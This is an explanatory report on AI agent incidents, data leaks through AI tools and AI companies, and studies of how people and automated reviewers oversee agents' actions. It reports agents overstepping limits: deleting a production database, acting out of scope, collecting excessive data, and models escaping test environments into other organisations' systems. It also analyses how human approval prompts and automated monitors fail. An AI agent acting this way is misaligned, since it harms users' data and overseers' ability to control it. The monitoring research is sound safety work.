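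The researchers started with 7,246 public records. According to a post by Cyera, these came from incident databases, research papers, news reports, developers' discussions and GitHub issues, which are public reports of software faults. Fewer than 5% of the records passed the check. The researchers sorted those into categories such as data destruction, data exposure, unauthorised actions, financial loss and "silent integrity failures", in which data becomes wrong without anyone noticing at first.

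Sources like these over-represent some kinds of incident. Programmers often discuss problems with their tools publicly on GitHub, so a coding agent that deletes a folder is likely to be recorded. An agent that sends a patient's letter to the wrong address is less likely to appear, because a hospital has no reason to report it there. Many of the GitHub reports are also based on one annoyed user's account.

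It is also unclear what the number 188 counts. The report defines these as the cases without an outside attacker, but the post describes them as the cases that "hit production". These definitions differ, because an agent can damage a production system with or without an attacker. Both might fit the same 188 cases, but more likely one description is imprecise.

Cyera has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product called Agent Guardian, and Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series written for that product's launch. This gives the company a reason to count doubtful cases and to present the total as alarming. It does not make the cases false, and anyone can check the public ones. It is safest to treat the collection as a list of things that have gone wrong at least once.

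### What case reports cannot show

To calculate an accident rate, we need to divide the number of accidents by the number of opportunities for one. For agents, the relevant number is how many tasks they carried out with similar access. Nobody publishes this figure, so 188 cases could reflect a dangerous technology or a fairly safe one that people use on an enormous scale. Incident counts can also rise while the risk per task falls, as would happen if incidents doubled in a year while the number of tasks grew tenfold.

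Surveys of companies do not fill the gap. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on a survey by the research firm EMA, but the headline figure is a share of companies, not of actions. Suppose every company ran the same number of agent tasks and each task had the same independent chance of going out of scope. By the formula used earlier for phishing clicks, the 65% figure would fit a chance of about 1% per task if each company ran 100 tasks, or about 0.01% if each ran 10,000.

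The survey suggests that public collections miss most cases of overreach. If close to 65% of large companies have seen an agent exceed its scope, there must have been far more than a few hundred such events. Many probably did no harm, which would be one reason nobody reported them.

Dramatic failures are the most likely to become public. Crane's post, which described a nine-second deletion and a confession, drew more than 6.8 million views. The Cost Explorer outage became widely known because Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records, which it did because OpenAI had just disclosed that some of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Without that search, the two organisations Anthropic first contacted might never have learned that a model had been in their systems.

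Databases that depend on news coverage inherit these biases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies incidents from news articles. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) is a single entry that combines breaches caused by agents with attacks carried out through them, so counting entries does not give the number of events. These databases can also repeat errors in the coverage. The ABC News report on PocketOS describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, although the two companies are separate. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* is worded more carefully and describes the deletion as having "reportedly" happened.

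The recorded incidents also lack a baseline. Employees delete databases and misconfigure roles too, and most of those accidents do not make the news. To judge whether agents make things worse, a researcher would need records of people and agents doing similar work with similar access, including times when nothing went wrong.

Safeguards are also hard to judge from incident reports, because the reports leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. Every reported accident involves a safeguard that was missing or failed. Other Railway customers may have kept account-wide tokens on their computers for years without losing anything. At other companies, a second reviewer may have stopped an agent from deleting a live system without anyone outside hearing about it. Case reports can show that a delay on deletions would have saved PocketOS's database, but not how many accidents such a delay prevents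 across all of Railway's customers.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that the disclosures OpenAI and Anthropic made nine days apart "do not establish an industry pattern". But they show that such failures can happen, which is sometimes all an engineer needs to know. Railway, for example, changed its API after an agent deleted one database, without waiting to learn how often this happens.

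## How do people leak secrets through AI tools and from AI companies?

Employees often leak secrets by pasting confidential text into chatbots. An agent can also find and pass on files that a company mistakenly left open to all its staff. AI companies' own secrets have leaked when somebody published the wrong file or an employee took them. Outsiders can spot an accidental publication within a day, though it may already be too late to recall the copies, whereas Google took 19 months to catch an engineer who was copying documents about its AI systems. The best-known cost figures come from studies that security companies paid for, and they cover much more than leaks.

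### Pasting secrets into chatbots

An early and much-cited case happened at Samsung in 2023. Korean media reported that soon after the company's chip division let staff use ChatGPT, engineers pasted in confidential source code to get help with the code, and another employee submitted a record of an internal meeting to turn it into minutes. Samsung banned such tools on company devices that May.

Employees can leak secrets when they only want help with their work, because text entered into a public chatbot goes to the provider's computers, outside the employer's control. The provider may store the text, let staff review it or, depending on the account's settings, use it to train later models. Anyone who breaks into the employee's account can also read old conversations. The employer usually cannot find out whether a secret has spread further.

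In January 2026, Politico reported a similar case at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had allegedly uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* attributes the account to four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The uploads reportedly set off automated alerts, and the department reviewed whether the uploads had exposed government information.

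CISA has confirmed part of this. Its spokeswoman told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". The claim about the documents, which were reportedly sensitive but not classified, comes from the unnamed officials. In February Senator Charles Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala in a letter whether the report was accurate, which documents he had uploaded, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove them.

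DHS barred most of its employees from using ChatGPT but made an exception for Gottumukkala, so his use would not count as shadow AI (AI tools that staff use for work without their employer's approval). If the report is right, the exception removed a safeguard from someone who probably handled more sensitive documents than most of his colleagues.

### How common is shadow AI?

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that 20% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach due to incidents involving shadow AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) puts the 2026 figure at 43% and describes it as a share of security incidents. It is probably a share of organisations too, because Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share more than doubled in a year, which fits the earlier 20%.

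IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its figures do not show how many companies in general have a problem with shadow AI, or how many employees use unapproved tools. Part of the increase may reflect wider use of AI at work.

Many of these organisations were also poorly placed to count shadow AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 68% had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, up from 63% a year earlier. An organisation that cannot detect shadow AI will undercount it. Only 38% required IT approval to deploy an AI tool, down from 45%. Without that requirement, an organisation will struggle to say which tools are unapproved.

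Banning the tools may not help much. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring insider risk, argues that a ban on agents pushes their use out of sight. DTEX would profit if employers followed its advice to monitor staff instead, but HSE's advice to review rules that people keep breaking supports the same conclusion. Samsung's engineers could have got the same help with less risk from an approved chatbot, under a contract that forbids the provider to train on the company's data.

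### How an agent finds a file that nobody meant to share

Suppose a partner at Dana's architecture firm writes a plan to close the firm's second office and saves it in a folder that everyone at the firm can open by default. This is a latent error. It does no harm for two years because the file is called "Options v4", nobody has a link to it, and nobody has a reason to browse that folder.

The firm then connects an agent to the shared drive. The software indexes the text of every file. When an employee makes a request, it searches all the files that the employee has permission to open. It can also match passages by meaning, so the employee no longer needs to know a file's name or the words in it to find it.

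Priya, an assistant, asks an AI agent to email suppliers the delivery addresses for next year. The agent searches the firm's files and finds the plan to close the second office in March. The software lets the agent read the plan because Priya has permission to open it. The agent drafts an email saying that the second office will close in March and that deliveries should go to the main office. Priya checks the addresses, which are correct, and sends the email. The suppliers learn about the closure before the staff do.

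The permission check worked as designed at every step, but it protected only the file. Once the agent had copied the closing date into an email, the folder's settings no longer controlled who could see the date. Unlike the users of Goel's agent, which had company-wide credentials, Priya could have opened the plan herself at any time in those two years, but she had never come across it.

DTEX warns about the "lethal trifecta", the combination of an agent's access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted outside content and ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to plant an instruction and receive the data. Priya's leak needed only the data access and the email, so a firm that protects its agent from malicious documents can still lose secrets this way.

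There is little direct evidence of how often such leaks happen. DTEX predicts that many unauthorised actions by agents will come from oversharing and misuse inside companies. The excessive data collection that Cao and colleagues observed suggests that agents will find overshared files if they can. In Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), 92% of respondents said that generative AI had changed how employees access and share information, but this figure does not show whether the change led to more leaks.

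In IBM's 2026 data, 92% of organisations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. That figure is less striking given that only 40% of all organisations in the sample reported using such controls. IBM counted attacks on AI models and applications, not accidental oversharing by employees.

### Two accidental exposures at Anthropic

Anthropic exposed internal material twice within a week in March 2026. The first time, it exposed close to 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Mythos. BeyondMachines, a cybersecurity site, traces the exposure to a configuration error in the system Anthropic used to manage its web content. A spokesperson attributed it to human error.

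The second exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Software companies usually publish such programs in a compressed form that is hard to read. Version 2.1.88, which Anthropic put on the public software registry npm on 30 March, also contained a source map, a file that translates the compressed program back into the original code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file the next day. The file revealed about 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

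Anthropic called the second leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, that somebody appeared to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic said that nobody had bypassed them, which would mean that the safeguards failed to stop the file.

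An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic then had 13 months to add an automatic check that rejects any release containing the original code, but either it added none or the check did not work. James Reason would have treated the repetition as a sign of a latent condition in the release process, regardless of who made the slip.

The leaked code was probably a greater loss than the draft announcement, which was written to be published and would not have stayed secret for long. The code showed competitors how Anthropic's harness directs the model and its tools, which is a large part of what makes Claude Code useful. It did not include the model's weights, the learned numbers a competitor would need to run the model itself.

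### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres that train large AI models. Drawing on evidence from his trial, The Wire China reports that he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He started in May 2022, the month he had a video call with the chairman of a Chinese start-up, which soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages and founded his own company in China, while still working for Google.

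In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

That description is now out of date. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

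In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. His fine was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

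It is unclear how much harm Ding did. He told investors he could build on Google's technology, but prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents.

### How accidental and deliberate leaks come to light

Google missed a chance to stop Ding three weeks before it caught him. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. An investigator called him, and Ding denied that he had another job. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. These steps might have been enough for a careless employee, but they relied on Ding telling the truth.

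In late December, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour later, 19 months after his first uploads.

Ding's copying of document text into Notes helped him avoid detection because it removed details, such as the author and original folder, that Google's monitoring software partly relied on. The software also recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, Ding's roughly 1,200 documents would account for about one in 1.8 million uploads and downloads in a year.

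Honest employees also leave a file's labels behind when they paste a paragraph from it into a chatbot, so software that recognises confidential files by those labels may miss the most ordinary kind of disclosure. The alerts at CISA reportedly did go off, but Gottumukkala was said to have uploaded whole documents, which may still have carried their labels.

Google also had contradictory records of Ding's location. While he was in China, his laptop was connecting from a Chinese internet address, but an intern swiped his badge at the office in California. Google did not flag the mismatch. An automatic comparison might have exposed him, but it would also have produced false alarms, since the intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another.

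In a more recent case, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room. OpenAI found the device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It then put a camera in the room, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television, according to the FBI's account in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. No court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

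The leak of Claude Code's source was much easier to discover than Ding's theft because anyone who downloaded the package could see the code, which is also why Anthropic could not get it back. Ding hid his activities for far longer, but once Google knew, it could lock his laptop and collect his devices, and the FBI could search his house. Someone who steals a secret for profit has a reason not to publish it, so a deliberate leak may be easier to contain once discovered. This comparison leaves out thieves who haven't been caught, who may have passed on everything they took.

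Accidental leaks and deliberate theft call for different precautions. An automatic check on each release can prevent accidents because the engineers are not trying to get around it. An employee who intends to steal will look for a route that nobody is checking, as Ding did with his notes, so the most dependable way to limit the loss is to restrict what that employee can open.

### What the cost studies measure, and who paid for them

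The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, estimates that negligent insiders cost an organisation an average of $10.3 million a year, up 17% from the year before (*2026 Cost of Insider Risks*, 2026). That figure covers nearly 14 incidents.

| Type of incident | Incidents per organisation per year | Average cost per incident | Cost per organisation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
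| Malicious insiders | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Stolen credentials | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |
| Total | 25.4 | | $19.5 million |

Negligence costs the most because it is the most frequent. A single negligent incident costs about as much as a malicious one.

DTEX sponsored the study and names shadow AI as one of the main drivers of the increase. But the study defines negligence very broadly. It includes employees who leave devices unsecured, ignore policies or forget to install updates, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* adds those who accidentally press the wrong button. The $10.3 million therefore doesn't show how much negligent chatbot use cost companies. The survey also ended in September 2025, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*, so it cannot cover the agents that companies adopted in 2026.

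*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) attributes 30% of the costs to technology, including licences for software used in responding to incidents. So some of the "cost of insider risk" is money that companies pay to firms like the study's sponsor rather than losses.

Ponemon's researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations that had each suffered at least one material insider event, so the average excludes organisations that had none. The surveyed organisations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million a year, or more than $17,800 per employee. Few small firms could survive that, so either these organisations were unusual or the estimates are too high.

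IBM's 2026 breach report puts the average cost per breach at $4.99 million, up 12%. Ponemon also did the research for this study, and IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsored and analysed it. It covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The researchers interviewed more than 3,550 security staff and executives (Claims Journal, 2026).

Two other IBM figures are easy to confuse with this average. IBM gives $6 million as the average cost of breaches in which attackers used AI, but Security Management reported it as the average for all breaches. IBM also once gave a figure of $4.99 million for breaches begun by malicious insiders, which matches the new overall average by coincidence. In the 2025 report, the insider figure was $4.92 million.

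Per incident, negligence in the Ponemon study cost about one-seventh as much as a breach in IBM's, so the headline figures don't show that negligence costs twice as much as a data breach. The breaches IBM studied each exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, while many of the negligent incidents were probably much smaller. IBM's costs also include lost business, which together with detection and escalation made up 63% of the total, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

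Both studies report large savings from the kinds of products their sponsors sell. Ponemon attributes savings of $5.1 million to software that analyses users' behaviour, and IBM attributes savings of $1.93 million per breach to extensive use of AI and automation in security. Organisations that buy such tools may also have larger security teams or better backups, so the tools may not account for all the savings.

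Neither average helps much in estimating the cost of losing a company's own secrets. Claude Code's source contained no sensitive customer data, so a method based on breached records would probably miss the leak or undervalue it. The restitution in Ding's case is also a poor guide, because a competitor that used Google's designs could have gained far more than $189,000.

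## Can people catch a dangerous action by approving each step?

People who approve an agent's steps one at a time while doing other work miss most of the dangerous ones. In the largest test so far, they stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated reviewer stopped about nine in ten. People do much better when requests are few, plainly worded, and often bad, but these conditions are rare in everyday work. The company that sells the reviewer paid for the test, and an earlier test by the same company found that the reviewer missed about a sixth of real overreach.

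### Why watching is hard

The problem is older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls and people stayed on to watch for faults. She pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, because they could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

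Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. A permission prompt resembles an alarm because it interrupts work until someone responds. But a plant alarm is supposed to sound only when something is wrong, whereas a prompt appears for every action of a certain kind, and nearly all of those actions are harmless. After approving 99 prompts in a day, a programmer expects to approve the hundredth too. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many permission prompts, is therefore much like habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating.

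*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation to warnings over three weeks. The researchers built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday, on their own phones. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. At the start, they refused 87% of these apps. By the end, students who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%.

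The students saw only about five warnings a day, so habituation does not require frequent prompts. They also knew exactly which requests to refuse, and the researchers had warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. In a separate experiment, the researchers used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over five days. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined overall.

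Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who get used to harmless notifications come to ignore security warnings too, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. An office worker who dismisses calendar reminders all morning may dismiss an agent's approval prompts too.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct test of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never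 ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with its automated reviewer, a separate AI model that checks an agent's actions before they run and blocks the ones it judges too risky. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and that people refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. People and the reviewer therefore both stopped 137 commands, whether calculated from the 143 that people refused (143 − 6) or the 937 that the reviewer blocked (937 − 800). The other cells can also be found by subtraction.

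| | Person approved | Person refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of these commands instead of 937. Adding the person raises the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it requires someone to answer prompts all day.

A person is most useful as a second check when they catch what the reviewer misses, but the testers did worse on the commands it missed. They refused 5% of the commands that the reviewer allowed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). The commands that the model allowed probably looked acceptable to people too.

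The testers' rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed flat. Fatigue within a session cannot be the main problem, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. A break after 20 prompts would at best bring them back to 17%. Many testers may have already developed a habit of approving from using their own coding tools. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case some of the decline comes from slower testers no longer being counted.

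### Does a 97% approval rate prove inattention?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its experiment supports that interpretation, but the approval rate alone does not, because someone who reads every prompt will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless.

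Suppose two programmers each review 1,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous, and each refuses 30. The first reads carefully and refuses all 10 dangerous commands, along with 20 others she doesn't want. The second refuses one dangerous command by luck and 29 others because they looked slow. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the second has let nine dangerous commands run.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is tired or inattentive, because a program that cannot get tired can have one too. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, it must get permission to act outside it. Under a setting called Auto-review, a separate agent judges these requests in the user's place, and OpenAI says it approves around 99% of them. Researchers can tell whether a reviewer is paying attention only if they know which requests were bad,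 as Anthropic did in its experiment.

### Why users reject so many plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions, so they evidently do not approve everything they are shown.

Attention may not explain all of the difference. Plans are probably wrong more often than single commands, and a user may reject a sound plan to change a detail. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans would have done harm, so the 39% does not measure accidents prevented.

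Even so, a plan suits a human reviewer better than a command does. It is usually written in ordinary language, and it arrives before the work starts, when the user still remembers what they asked for. Whether it is right depends mostly on what the user wanted, and the user knows that better than any program. Bainbridge argued that plant operators cannot check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, so they can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions are acceptable. She doubted they could do even this when the computer's judgement was better than theirs. That doubt applies less to a choice about somebody's own files, because the owner's wishes determine which choice is right.

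Developers' reasons for stepping in fit this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These answers suggest that developers watch mainly for departures from what they asked for, although risky commands may simply be rarer.

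If Dana's agent had shown her a plan to delete the folders of all finished projects, she would probably have objected, because she wanted an archive. She would probably not have noticed the hospital extension, since the plan would have been based on the same out-of-date list. A plan also cannot cover what an agent improvises later. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, and a plan for that task would hardly have included deleting the production database.

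### What developers say about their own habits

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

Some of the 18 practitioners in the accompanying interviews gave reasons. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept arriving. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third practitioner admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Practitioners may still be more careful with some requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write,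 delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

Anthropic's experiment casts doubt on these answers. If nearly half of the testers had been reading prompts carefully, far more than 13.6% should have refused a clearly dangerous command. However, the testers and the practitioners were different people, and the practitioners were describing their own work, where a mistake would have consequences for them.

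*Let the Agent Do It?* also warns designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some proposed permission systems use a person's past answers to predict what they would allow in future. Suppose a programmer approves 200 deletions in a week because she has a deadline. A system that learned from those answers might start deleting files without asking, even though she never decided to allow that.

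Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were about as likely as other developers to approve agents' actions without close review. In their survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer may therefore read every line of an agent's code and still approve the commands it runs without close review, although a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

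Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Hearing about accidents is unlikely to make anyone careless. People who use agents heavily probably both hear more stories and click through more prompts, although the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. Still, this gives employers little reason to expect that circulating accident reports will make staff read their prompts. The phishing trials were similarly discouraging about training.

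Some people stop answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, the user had allowed all actions to run without a prompt, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A few reports involved both problems. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Without an automated reviewer, the agent's actions in those sessions would realistically go unreviewed.

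### Do standing rules work better?

People who tire of prompts could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as trying to buy a lounge pass or to post publicly that the user was travelling.

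Yan compared three arrangements. In case-by-case approval, participants allowed or denied every action. In the filtered version, an AI model had already let eight actions through, and participants decided on the other ten. In the version with standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

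| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Average time spent deciding | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| AI filter, then approval | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including set-up | 39.6% |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI filter, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

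Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants also often went against their earlier views. Some had answered "never" when asked about similar actions before the simulated day, but then set the rule to "ask". In those cases, they approved 24 of 56 overreach actions.

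The popularity of "ask" explains why people who wrote rules still had to decide, but not why they approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. Some cautious participants had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt, which would leave less cautious people answering, but that accounts for only part of the gap. When the assistant tried to add travel insurance, 19 of the 31 participants who saw the prompt approved. If the other four had seen it and refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 35% under case-by-case approval. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's design cannot test that explanation.

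Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" as their rule for private information. A "never" rule would have worked perfectly, since both of the actions that read private information were overreach. But participants did not know what would come up that day, and a ban might have blocked something they needed.

The AI filter flagged all seven overreach actions and three actions that the tasks required. Blocking all ten would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three required actions, including the ride to the airport. The software instead asked participants about each one, and they approved 46% of the overreach. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make participants more alert, at least in such a short session.

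### Why did people do better in Yan's study?

Under case-by-case approval, Yan's participants stopped overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. Yan's participants spent only about eight seconds on each decision, so the gap is more likely due to differences between the two studies than to longer deliberation.

Participants in Yan's study only had to supervise. They were told to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if "supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had coding work to do, and each prompt interrupted it.

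Bad requests were also far more common in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test, where testers met one planted command in an entire session. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants met one every two or three prompts and had good reason to keep looking.

The wording of the prompts probably also mattered. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, such as "Read your private messages". A coding agent typically asks the user to approve a command, and even a short command can start a long script whose contents the prompt does not show.

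Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give some idea of how much the prompt itself contributes. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine, so only someone who knew how the agent had made the file could see the problem.

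Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a display that quoted the user's restriction and stated what the action would lead to. A plain log of the same facts in time order lowered the share to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. The further drop to 24.2% could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version.

| Study and prompt | Requests per person | Bad requests | Bad requests stopped |
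|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous command in a coding session | Sometimes more than 50 | One | 13.6% |
| Yan, plain description of each action | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 12 | 6 | 75.8% |

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, better information raised the share of bad requests that volunteers stopped by about 31 percentage points. But volunteers with the conventional prompt still stopped 45%, far more than Anthropic's testers did even early in a session. The prompt's wording therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's. The frequency of bad requests and the reviewers' undivided attention probably explain much of the rest. This inference compares studies whose requests also differed in difficulty, and an experiment that varied only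 the share of bad requests would be a better test.

The two studies also counted different things. An action counted as overreach if the user had not asked for it, even though some participants may have been happy with it. Under case-by-case approval, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. They stopped 68% of the overreach if that call is excluded, so Yan's figure may understate their judgement.

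Anthropic's result is probably the better guide to how a programmer behaves at work, where dangerous requests are rare and the programmer is busy with something else. Yan's participants also spent only about 11 minutes on the study. The students who used the app store did well at first too, but among those who saw unchanging warnings, performance fell by 32 percentage points in three weeks.

### How far to trust the automated reviewer

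Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. Frequent prompts limit how much work people can hand to an agent. In auto mode, the automated reviewer replaces most prompts, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in this mode. Anthropic published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many Claude Code users. In October it said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

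The conflict of interest matters more for the reviewer's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%, because independent researchers have also found that people are bad at this kind of checking. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, only 14% of participants immediately noticed a change in the text of a message they had seen many times in quick succession. The reviewer's score depends heavily on which commands went into the test, and Anthropic describes them only as clearly dangerous.

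The artificial setting could have pushed the testers' rate in either direction. They had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they might be more careful at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the reviewer refused harmless commands in this study. This is a more serious gap, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

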